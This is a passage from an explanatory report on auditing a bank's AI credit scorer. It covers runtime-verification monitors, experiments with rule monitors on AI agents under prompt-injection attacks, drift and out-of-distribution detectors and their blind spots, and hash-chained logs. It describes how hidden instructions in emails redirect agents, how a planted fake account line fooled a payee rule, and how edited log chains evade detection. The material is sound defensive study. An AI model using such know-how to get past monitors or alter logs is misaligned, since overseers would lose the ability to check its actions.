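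An auditor who works this way can run only the checks built into the calculation. A check for unsafe tool calls would not reveal that the bank's code had divided an income by 12 twice. Luo and colleagues also designed SealCall to protect users from a curious auditor, and they assume that the controller is honest. But in a regulator's audit, the bank would run the controller and could encrypt a harmless call in place of the real one.

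## Limits fixed in advance and how they are checked

If every record contains the age, loan amount, score and review, a program can compare each application with the bank's declared limits. Strictly, an out-of-bounds event is a breach of a limit set down before the system ran. A statistical detector might flag an application with an unusual yearly income of €3 million, but that application is not out of bounds because the bank declared no limit on income.

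Fixing the limit beforehand stops the bank from changing it later to fit an awkward case. If the bank raises its upper age limit to 80 on Tuesday, a 79-year-old's application from Monday is still out of bounds. The log therefore needs to record every change to a limit and when it took effect. Otherwise the bank could check Monday's applications against Tuesday's limits and find nothing wrong.

### Single values, sequences and conditions of use

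A limit on a single value is the easiest to check, but its wording still has to be exact. An applicant aged 75 and a half is "between 18 and 75" if the form records age in whole years, but not if the program calculates exact age from the date of birth.

Limits on an AI agent's individual actions are often written as text patterns. AgentWall, Aravind's recording and approval layer, allows an action, refuses it or asks the user. In a test with 14 tool calls, it made the intended decision on 13, with an average delay of 0.2 milliseconds. It refused the other call, a command to delete a temporary folder, when it should have asked the user, because the rule against deleting the whole disk matched every path that began with the same character. Fourteen calls are too few to estimate an error rate, but this mistake is typical of limits written as patterns.

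Other limits apply to sequences of events, so checking them requires a record of earlier events. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives examples from banking. One rule requires the bank to report any transaction above $2,000 within three units of time. Another bars the customer from making further transactions until the bank has reported the first. Under this second rule, a later payment of $50 is a violation only if the earlier transaction is still unreported.

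A third kind of limit covers the conditions of use. For self-driving cars, engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system was designed for, which might include motorways, daylight and dry weather. A car can keep to the speed limit and stay in its lane but still be outside its domain because it is snowing. The loan scorer's domain might be consumer loans in euros to residents of one country. An application for €40,000 to refit a fishing boat would then be outside the domain because it is for a business loan, even if the age, amount and score are all within their limits.

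These conditions are hard to monitor because they may not appear in the system's inputs. If the application form doesn't ask what the loan is for, the wrapper can't detect that it is for a fishing boat. The bank might also limit the scorer to periods when unemployment is close to the level in its training data, but then the wrapper needs figures from a statistics office, which arrive weeks late.

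### From a written rule to a verdict

Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a formally written rule, either live or from a log. It needs only the events from that run, so it works on a model that nobody can inspect. Ellul and colleagues compare the Maltese harness to runtime verification because both can keep a system within expected bounds regardless of what it has learnt.

A monitor can check the bank's review rule when a refusal letter leaves, by looking back for the review. But a refusal that sits in a queue for three months never breaks the rule, because no letter goes out. Suppose the bank therefore adds a deadline, so that a person must review every refusal within 48 hours. Checking it takes four steps:

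1. **Write the rule in a formal language.** Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on", so the rule becomes G(refused(*x*) → F≤₄₈ₕ reviewed(*x*)). This forces the bank to settle details. If the 48 hours include weekends, a refusal at 17:00 on Friday is overdue at 17:00 on Sunday.
2. **Compile the rule into a monitor.** A program translates the formula into a small machine that moves between states. For one refusal, the states are waiting, reviewed and overdue.
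3. **Feed it the events in order.** The monitor doesn't have to store the whole log, only the open refusals and their deadlines. With 3,000 refusals a day, that is at most about 6,000 deadlines.
4. **Return a verdict.** The rule is violated if no possible continuation of the log could satisfy it, and satisfied if every possible continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet known".

The three verdicts come from *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007). The paper argues that a monitor with only two verdicts is misleading, because it can't distinguish a rule safely satisfied from one the system could still break. Its monitors also reach a verdict at the earliest event that determines whether the rule is satisfied or broken.

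*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a different mechanism that is easier for staff to follow. After every event, the monitor rewrites the rule to state what the system still has to do. In the bank's case, after a refusal at 09:00 on Monday, the rule would become "review this application by 09:00 on Wednesday, and keep applying the rule to later refusals".

Here is the 48-hour rule on a short log:

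| Time | Event | Verdict for the application |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The system refuses A | A: not yet known |
| Monday 15:00 | The system refuses B | B: not yet known |
| Tuesday 10:00 | An employee reviews A | A: satisfied |
| Wednesday 15:01 | Clock signal, no review of B | B: violated |
| Thursday 09:00 | An employee reviews B | B: still violated |
| Thursday 11:00 | The system refuses C | C: not yet known |

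The rule covers all refusals, so B's missed deadline violates it permanently. If the employee had reviewed B in time, the verdict on the whole rule would still be "not yet known", because the bank could miss a later deadline. A monitor is therefore more useful if it gives a verdict for each application. One version of Alamdari and colleagues' monitor starts again after each violation, so it can count violations.

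To find B's violation, the monitor needs a clock signal or a later entry to show that the deadline has passed. It also has to rule out a missing entry. *POLIMON* (2024) describes a monitor that requires a sequence number on each event so that it can handle late ones. If entries 17 and 19 have arrived but 18 has not, entry 18 could be B's review, so the monitor can't yet report a violation. A's verdict stands whatever entry 18 contains. Someone who holds back an entry could postpone the report of a violation indefinitely, so an auditor should also ask for a list of refusals that are past their deadline without a verdict.

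Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if every event is labeled correctly. In the bank's log, the label "reviewed" may mean only that an employee clicked a button. If the employee clicks through 200 refusals in ten minutes, the monitor will report "satisfied" for all 200.

### Why the rule needs a deadline

Suppose the bank's manual requires only that a person eventually review every refusal, or G(refused(*x*) → F reviewed(*x*)). If the log ends on Thursday with no review for B, the rule has not been violated, because the review could come on Friday. However long the log grows, a later entry could still record the missing review. No finite log can therefore prove a violation, and none can prove compliance either, because a later refusal might never be reviewed.

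Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, contrast the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which no monitor can decide, with the same rule under a time limit. They also show that, for a widely used timed logic, a rule's form can be enough to establish that a monitor will detect its violations, so software can check this before anyone deploys the rule. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) also adds a time limit, replacing the requirement that a robot with a low battery goes to its charging station with a requirement that it sets off within a fixed delay.

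Some monitors divide "not yet known" into "possibly satisfied" and "possibly violated", which would at least draw attention to B. But an auditor can't report a possible violation as a breach. It is better to look for missing deadlines in the bank's rules before the system goes live.

### What to do about a breach

Runtime verification only detects a breach, and the bank has to decide separately how to respond. The weakest response is to log the breach, which is reasonable while staff are testing a new limit or if they can easily reverse the effects.

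An alarm helps only if someone reads it in time. Ellul and colleagues cite the financial firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a bug in a trading algorithm.

Blocking stops the action before it takes effect. The wrapper can withhold a score of 1,040 or a letter that nobody has reviewed. But it can't block a breach of the 48-hour rule, because there is no action to stop. It can only warn an employee after, say, 40 hours.

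The fourth response is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers trust. Aviation uses this approach for components too complex to verify by conventional methods, such as a flight controller that contains a neural network. The standard ASTM F3269 calls it run-time assurance. The complex component normally flies the aircraft while a monitor compares the aircraft's state with a safety boundary. If the aircraft gets too close to the boundary, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function thoroughly, but they can assume that the neural network might produce any command.

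The monitor has to switch to the recovery function before the system breaches the limit. For example, a drone that must stay above 30 metres may be sinking at 10 metres per second. If the recovery function needs two seconds of steady braking to stop the descent, the drone falls another 10 metres, so the monitor has to switch at 40 metres. If the monitor checks the height only twice a second, the drone can fall 5 metres between checks, so the threshold rises to 45 metres.

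A bank's fallback could be an employee, or a scorecard that awards fixed points for income, debts and payment history. Both are easier to examine than the model. But unlike the drone, the bank has no safe state to return to, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant and a wrong approval can leave them with a debt they can't repay.

### Experiments with AI agents

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rule monitors on recordings of AI agents. Their main source was AgentDojo, a public collection of test runs in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other texts that an agent reads. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one class of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They then checked the recordings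 against these rules, using either an existing monitor, MonPoly, or their own implementation of the rules.

In the runs with the language model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. The results for banking tasks show why:

| Rules and tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
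| Five general rules, banking tasks | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Only the rule on moving money, banking tasks | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payments only to known payees, banking tasks | 70.0% | 24.0% |

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start of a run and cannot approve anything later. The required approval was therefore always missing, and the rules flagged nearly every risky action, legitimate or not. In another collection, where users could reply, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything. So the false alarms came largely from the recordings rather than from the method. But if the bank's payslip agent handled 10,000 cases a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 29.3% of them, employees would still have 2,930 cases to check. At five minutes each, that is a day's work for about 30 people.

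The rule on known payees reduced false alarms by flagging a payment only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the run as a party to a transaction. But an attacker could defeat it by planting one line that looked like an account entry, which made the monitor accept 94% of the payments it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. This blocked the attack without changing the detection or false alarm rates.

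The monitor, MonPoly, added negligible delay. It processed at least 52,000 events a second, so it could check a day's log of 120,000 events in under three seconds. But a rule fired before the final harmful action in only 52.4% of successful attacks, typically one tool call earlier. In 17.7% a rule fired only at that action, and in the rest no rule fired. Because the study replayed recordings, it can't show what an agent would have done after a block. The recordings also had no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with deadlines only on logs they wrote themselves.

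Alamdari and colleagues compared their monitor with language models that read a log and judged compliance directly. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulated worlds. When the monitor was used, a language model only labelled the events, and the monitor checked their order. Small models used this way matched or beat the largest models that judged compliance directly.

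This comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because the correct answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. A separate test on artificial logs avoids this problem. Small models checking a simple rule about two events began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule but got worse on more complex ones. Newer models may do better, but the bank's log can easily have 10,000 entries between a refusal and its review, and a conventional monitor handles that distance easily.

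The group also tried to prevent violations. Their system sampled possible next steps, and if it predicted a violation within three steps, it picked the best of five outputs, reminded the model of the rule, or switched to a copy of the model whose only instructions were to follow the rules. For every model and simulated world, at least one of these responses reduced violations without significantly reducing task performance. But the copy was still a language model, so unlike an aircraft's recovery function, it was no easier to verify than the original.

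Other studies report better results. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) combined rules about place, time and the meaning of text in simulated missions such as evacuating casualties. Blocking rule violations reduced the attackers' success rate to zero, with no observed false alarms and a delay of microseconds per event. Using only one or two of the three kinds of rule let a substantial share of attacks through. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applied its rules while the agent was generating actions, and reports 100% compliance and no harm on several benchmarks. A simulation can supply every field the rules need, which probably explains part of the difference from the AgentDojo results. A bank should expect similar results only if its log is equally complete.

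### When every limit holds and the outcome is unfair

All these experiments measure whether a monitor detects breaches or attacks that someone defined beforehand. Limits protect people only if they cover the harm that occurs. Most of the 2,000 dropped records came from self-employed people. Suppose the model trained without those records approves 45% of self-employed applicants but 60% of employees with similar finances. A refused applicant may be 41, ask for €12,000, score 430 and have a proper review. Every decision is within all four limits, so the monitor reports no breach.

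The bank can respond by declaring a limit on the group's results, for example that the approval rate for self-employed applicants over the last 30 days must stay within 10 percentage points of the rate for employees. A monitor can check this limit, but it has to count approvals and applications. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that a common form of temporal logic can't naturally express a limit on a rate over a rolling window, so the bank needs a language that includes counts and averages. Alamdari and colleagues leave fairness and other quantitative properties to future work.

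Such a limit works well for large groups. If the true approval rate is *p* and the group has *n* applicants, the observed rate will usually be within

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of *p*, where "usually" means about 95% of the time. With 1,000 self-employed applicants a day and a true rate of 60%, this margin is 3 percentage points, so a 15-point gap shows up within a day.

For a group of 25 applicants a week, such as self-employed people under 25 in one region, the margin of error is 19 percentage points. Suppose the bank approves 60% of employees, and the monitor raises an alarm when fewer than half of this group are approved. If the group's true approval rate is also 60%, the monitor will raise a false alarm in about 15% of weeks. If the true rate has fallen to 45%, it will miss the problem in about 30% of weeks. Kekatos and colleagues' banking results are also imprecise because the sample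 is small. Their 24% false alarm rate for known payees comes from 6 of 25 harmless runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 43.4%.

If the bank waits 16 weeks for more data, it will have 400 applicants and a margin of 5 points, enough to detect the gap with some confidence. But by then it will have refused about 60 people whom it would have approved at the employees' rate. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If the bank tests 20 groups every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can expect 52 false alarms a year even if it treats everyone equally.

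A breach of a group limit doesn't prove unfairness. The self-employed applicants may have had less stable incomes that month. To find out whether their scores were too low, the bank would need to know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, which it can't observe because it never lent them the money. The limit is still worth keeping because an auditor can use the gap to decide where to look. But the bank has to choose the groups in advance, and it may overlook the one that its model scores unfairly.

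## Detecting inputs and behaviour unlike those tested

A yearly income of €3 million breaks none of the bank's four limits. But if no borrower in the training data earned more than €400,000, nobody has tested how scorer-12 treats such an applicant. The application is out of bounds in a second, looser sense, because it differs from the cases the bank used to train and test the model. A stream of applications can also differ from those cases as a whole, even if each application looks ordinary. No written limit covers either difference, so the wrapper has to measure it statistically, and the bank has to decide how large it must be to raise an alarm.

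### Strange cases, changing inputs and changing answers

Out-of-distribution detection looks for single inputs, such as one loan application, that come from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of shift. Under a covariate shift, the model can still give the correct answer, for example when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a cartoon of a cat. Under a semantic shift, none of the available answers is correct, for example when the same classifier receives a picture of an aeroplane. A semantic shift also occurs when an applicant uploads a rental contract to the bank's payslip agent, because the contract contains no income to extract.

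Drift is a change in the stream over time. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) defines virtual drift as a change in *p*(*x*), the mix of inputs, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the relation between inputs and correct answers, stays the same. Real drift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*). If an advertising campaign gradually raises the share of applicants under 30 from 20% to 35%, and they repay as often as similar applicants did before, the drift is virtual. If rents rise and borrowers with the same age, income and debts repay in 88% of cases instead of 95%, the drift is real, even if the applications look like last year's. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors use "concept drift" only for real drift.

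Systems built on language models can drift in more ways. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the rules on refusals. If the vendor updates the payslip agent's model, the extracted incomes can change even if the payslips stay the same, and a detector that checks only the payslips will miss the change.

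### Why real drift is invisible at first

The wrapper has the application *x* and the score *f*(*x*). As long as the model doesn't change, any statistic computed from them depends only on *x*. If the mix of applications stays the same, the distribution of that statistic does too, no matter how many borrowers stop repaying. Without the correct answers, a monitor can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of both kinds, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states.

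Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans from the US lender Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored loans from the next ten years, while four monitors checked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. Solozobov then reversed the repayment outcome of 3% of loans in the first of those years, rising to 25% in the later ones, without changing the inputs. Every monitor gave exactly the same readings as before. This result was inevitable because the monitors never used the outcomes, so the test illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it.

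Outcomes in consumer credit take 12 to 36 months to arrive. If the bank approves 7,000 applications a day, it will have approved over 2.5 million loans before the first year's outcomes are complete. It can shorten the wait by watching for early signs, such as missed first payments.

A few correct labels make monitoring much more effective where people can check answers quickly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels produced by another model. In a test on a question-answering language model, the method raised the alarm sooner after the questions became harder, and kept false alarms below the 15% target. Reviewers cannot provide correct labels for outcomes that are not yet known, such as whether a loan applicant will repay in 2028.

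### Scoring a single case

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. If the model assigns a probability to each possible answer *c*, the confidence score is

*s*(*x*) = max over *c* of *p*(*y* = *c*|*x*),

and the wrapper flags cases with a low score. A model that gives a 97% chance of repayment has a confidence of 0.97, and one that gives 52% has 0.52. But the applicant at 0.52 may be a perfectly ordinary borderline case. The applicant with €3 million may get 0.99, because higher incomes went with better repayment throughout the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this is a basic flaw of the method, because uncertainty about which answer is right differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the model's domain.

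Other detectors measure distance. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, *e*(*x*), before it computes an answer. The squared Mahalanobis distance compares this list with the training data:

*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c) Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ.

Here *μ*_c is the average list for training cases with answer *c*, and Σ describes how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the list has only one number, *d* is the square of its distance from the nearest average, measured in standard deviations. For example, if that average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a value of 80 gives *d* = 3² = 9. If a scorer has no such internal representation, the bank can apply the formula to the application's fields.

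Distance scores fail to detect strange cases when the model never learned the features that make them strange. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random strange case is scored as stranger than a random normal one. The distance score reached 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats.

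### The population stability index

Banks have long compared whole populations of applicants, because a change in the population can warn them before repayment data arrive (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reviews the methods). The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides a field such as age into bins and compares each bin's share in the reference data, *p*ᵢ, with its current share, *q*ᵢ:

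PSI = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

Suppose half the reference applicants were under 40 and half were older, and the shares are now 60% and 40%. Then

PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04.

A common rule of thumb sets the alarm at 0.2, which these two bins would reach only if their shares were about 72% and 28%. A small bin can also reach 0.2 by itself if it grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants, because it then contributes 0.075 × ln(16), or about 0.21.

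The index detects sudden faults well. If the error in conversion code 3.4 had affected every application, most incomes would have fallen into the lowest bin, and the PSI for income would have exceeded 0.2 the same day.

The rule-of-thumb threshold does not change with sample size. With *B* bins, *n* new cases and a much larger reference set, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (*B* − 1)/*n*. For ten bins and 50 cases that is 0.18, almost at the threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days without drift, using ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 and on none with 300. Singh also writes that correcting for multiple tests sharply reduced the false alarms of other detectors, but the counts in the paper's tables are the same with and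 without the correction.

With 10,000 applications a day, chance contributes only about 0.0001 to a two-bin index. An index of 0.04 therefore reflects a real change, although it is only a fifth of the usual threshold. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) turns the index into a statistical test that accounts for chance. But in large samples, such tests also flag changes that nobody needs to act on. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. The bank therefore needs both a test to rule out chance and a separate threshold for how large a change must be to matter.

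A fixed reference also becomes outdated. On the unaltered Lending Club data, the input index exceeded Solozobov's threshold of 0.25 every year from 2009, and all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012. After that, the combined alarm could not rise any further in response to a new problem.

### Tests that run every day

As with the group limits, false alarms add up when the bank repeats a test. If each daily test independently has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or nearly 80%. Sequential tests control false alarms over the whole period. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, do this with imaginary bets:

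1. The bank sets aside a fixed sample of past applications.
2. A program ranks each new application against this sample, for example by income.
3. Before seeing each rank, the program uses earlier ranks to choose a bet *λ*ₜ on whether it will be high or low. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 + *λ*ₜ*Z*ₜ, where *Z*ₜ is the difference between the rank's value and the value expected without any change.
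4. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/*α*.

If the population hasn't changed, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the test runs. For *α* = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If a change lets each application multiply the wealth by 1.1, the alarm comes after 32 applications.

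Some tests offer a weaker guarantee with a similar formula. Those in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) keep the average time to a false alarm to at least 1/*α* observations. With *α* = 0.05, this permits a false alarm every 20 applications on average. To limit false alarms to one a month, the bank would have to set 1/*α* at 300,000. The guarantee strictly holds only as the reference sample grows, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments, which covered text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. Monitors that learned during the test what kind of change to look for detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level.

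Sequential tests can react slowly when a change follows a long stable period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, reduce this delay by restarting the betting. The guarantee also slows detection somewhat. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift. Two older detectors, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried.

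Every such test has blind spots. If half of the applicants become richer and half poorer, the average rank can stay the same, so Kuang and Xia provide a second test for changes in spread. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a very large shift that one widely used family of sequential tests could not detect. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) shows that, for independent data, these tests cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of their scores unchanged. In its experiment, a test set up for handwritten digits did not detect a stream of suitably chosen letters.

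### Recent benchmark results

Benchmarks often report a "false-positive rate at 95%", which they define in one of two ways. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal cases, then measure the share of strange cases it also accepts. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets it so that the detector catches 95% of strange cases, then measures the share of normal cases it flags. Under both definitions a perfect detector gets 0% and guessing gets about 95%, but only the second indicates how many false alarms reviewers will receive.

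Li and colleagues found an average rate above 60% for confidence-type scores across 14 image models. They also tested BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, but the rate was above 92% on two other collections of sentence pairs.

*AP-OOD* (2026) tested whether detectors could distinguish five unfamiliar kinds of text from the training data of Pythia-160M, a small language model:

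| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD, the paper's new method | 86.7% | 55.8% |
| Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text | 77.6% | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.8% | 76.1% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 65.3% | 89.6% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The new method's false-positive rate was 1.5% on Twitter posts but 91.5% on reports, so a bank can't infer from a good average that a detector will work on its own documents.

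Detecting a change in a stream is easier, because evidence accumulates over many cases. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose between fixed options. When some categories of news article became much more frequent than others, detectors based on confidence and internal representations missed the change. A simple comparison of how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of these changes, with the alarm set to trigger on at most 5% of unchanged streams. However, the imbalances were large, at 10 or 100 to 1.

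Iovine and colleagues used 16 data streams to compare ten detectors that monitor a model's errors. Gradual drift was harder to detect than abrupt drift, and no detector was best on every measure. The results depended heavily on the model. On one stream, the detector DDM went 238,456 cases between false alarms with one model and 1,408 with another. At the bank's volume, that is one false alarm every 24 days with the first model and seven a day with the second.

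Calibrating a detector on the wrong data can be just as damaging. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data produced false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real streams, because shuffling had removed the streams' natural changes over time. Thresholds set on data in the original order eliminated the false alarms, but the detector missed nearly all the faults the researchers introduced.

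### Ten odd applications in 10,000

Suppose the bank has a much better detector, which catches 95% of odd applications and wrongly flags only 1% of normal ones. If 10 of the day's 10,000 applications are odd, it raises

0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 99.9 ≈ 109 alarms.

Fewer than 10 of these alarms are real, or about one in twelve. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes nine hours a day. To make half the alarms real at the same detection rate, the bank would need to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold would lower the false-positive rate, but the detector would also miss more odd cases.

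Reviewers soon learn that the next alarm is probably false. Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore alarms or switch them off. A reviewer who closes every alarm unread would still be right 91% of the time, so a high rate of agreement with later checks doesn't show that the reviewer read the alarms.

False alarms also clutter the log, which gains about 40,000 alarm entries a year, some 36,500 of them false. An auditor can learn little from the daily count, because there would be about 100 alarms even without any odd applications, and chance moves that number up or down by about 10. If there are 109 alarms one day and 100 the next, the auditor can't conclude that anything changed.

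### When detection is impossible

The theoretical results concern a detector that learns only from normal data and must work for every strange source in a given class. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can approach the best possible performance if that class includes every source. The main obstacle is that data from normal and strange sources can overlap. If a fraudster submits the same age, income and debts as an honest applicant, nothing in the application distinguishes them.

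Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when strange and normal inputs never overlap. It assumes infinitely many possible inputs and a family of detectors with limited complexity, such as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. For such networks, learning becomes possible when the number of possible inputs is finite.

The bank's form technically meets this condition, but that helps little. Whole-number ages, loan amounts and incomes up to €200,000 alone allow about 570 billion combinations. At 10,000 applications a day, the bank would need more than 150,000 years to receive each one once.

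Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) offer a more useful answer in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they let the amount of data needed depend on the source instead of requiring one figure for all sources. Even then, separation between normal and strange inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if the gap between them has at least a fixed size. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one can state in advance how much data is enough. An income entered in cents instead of euros may be far enough from normal inputs to leave the required gap, but a careful forgery won't be.

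Li and colleagues raise a different objection to common methods, which is that training a model to separate known answers does not require it to learn what makes an unknown case different. One remedy, training on examples of strange inputs, improved detection of most new objects in one test but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Another, adding an "anything else" answer, worked only for strange inputs similar to those in training. Larger models helped, but even the largest had an error of over 5% that no detector using its internal representation could remove.

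### What an auditor needs to test the detector

The AI Act's monitoring duties don't prescribe a detector or a threshold, so an auditor has to examine the bank's choice. For each application, flagged or not, the log should hold the detector's score and version, and the threshold in force. It should also record which reference data the detector used, what the reviewer found, and who changed a threshold, when and why.

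Suppose alarms fall from 109 a day in May to 40 a day in June. If the log includes every application's score, the auditor can apply May's threshold to June's scores. If that again gives about 109 alarms a day, alarms fell because the threshold was raised, not because the applicants were more ordinary. The auditor can't check this with a log that contains only alarms.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for language-model agents, gives each alert an identifier and logs it with the user's prompt and the example text that triggered it. Users mark alerts as true or false, and the marked prompts become new examples for the detector. Wrongly marking a real alert as false may therefore make the detector miss similar prompts later, although the system is designed to test each new set of examples first. The log for such a detector needs to record which version of the example set produced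 each score.

An auditor can use the reviewers' findings to compute precision, the share of alarms that were real. For drift, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also measures the share of drift episodes detected and the time to detection. It counts several alarms for one episode as a single detection. The detection time covers only detected episodes, so a detector that finds one episode in ten immediately and misses the rest gets a perfect time.

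Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the base-rate example, the 9,891 unflagged applications contain an average of 0.5 odd ones. If an auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% are odd, which still allows for up to 99 missed cases a day. Showing with the same confidence that the system misses no more than one a day would take about 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours of work. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that audits should be treated as statistical estimates of this kind, with their uncertainty stated.

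Two other methods take less work but give partial answers. The auditor can check applications just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common, but this doesn't give a miss rate for the rest. The auditor can also run a few hundred invented odd applications through a copy of the detector, but this measures only how well it catches the kinds of oddity the auditor thought of.

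## Whether a log was changed after it was written

An auditor can learn something by applying May's threshold to June's scores only if nobody has edited the scores since they were logged. One way to protect a log is to make it tamper-proof, so nobody can change it. The other is to make it tamper-evident, so an auditor can find out if someone with enough access has changed it.

Making a log tamper-proof takes special hardware. Schneier and Kelsey note in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries, but a write-once disk or a paper printout can. Some modern systems send every entry to a storage device that cannot overwrite anything, and wait for the entry to be stored before continuing. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that this slows busy systems considerably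 and is impractical on rented cloud servers. Most audit logs are therefore designed only to be tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected but not prevented.

### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry *e*ᵢ also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Here is a short chain from the bank's log, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the usual 64:

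| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 48213: score 430, refused | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Application 48214: score 515, refused | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Application 48215: score 640, approved | b40a | 19f3 |
| 4 | Application 48216: score 388, refused | 19f3 | e852 |

Entry 2 is awkward for the bank because the cut-off was 500. Suppose an employee changes the score from 515 to 485. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 2d97 instead of b40a. If the employee also replaces b40a with 2d97 in entry 2, the new hash doesn't match the previous hash recorded in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 changes that entry's own hash, which breaks the link to entry 4. Once the employee has corrected entry 4 too, the chain is valid again, but it ends in 63bf instead of e852, so only someone who knows the old final hash can detect the change.

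The bank and the auditor must convert log entries to bytes in exactly the same way before hashing them. If one program writes an income as 2617 and the other as 2617.0, the hashes differ and an unchanged log looks altered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a binary format with strict rules for numbers and field order.

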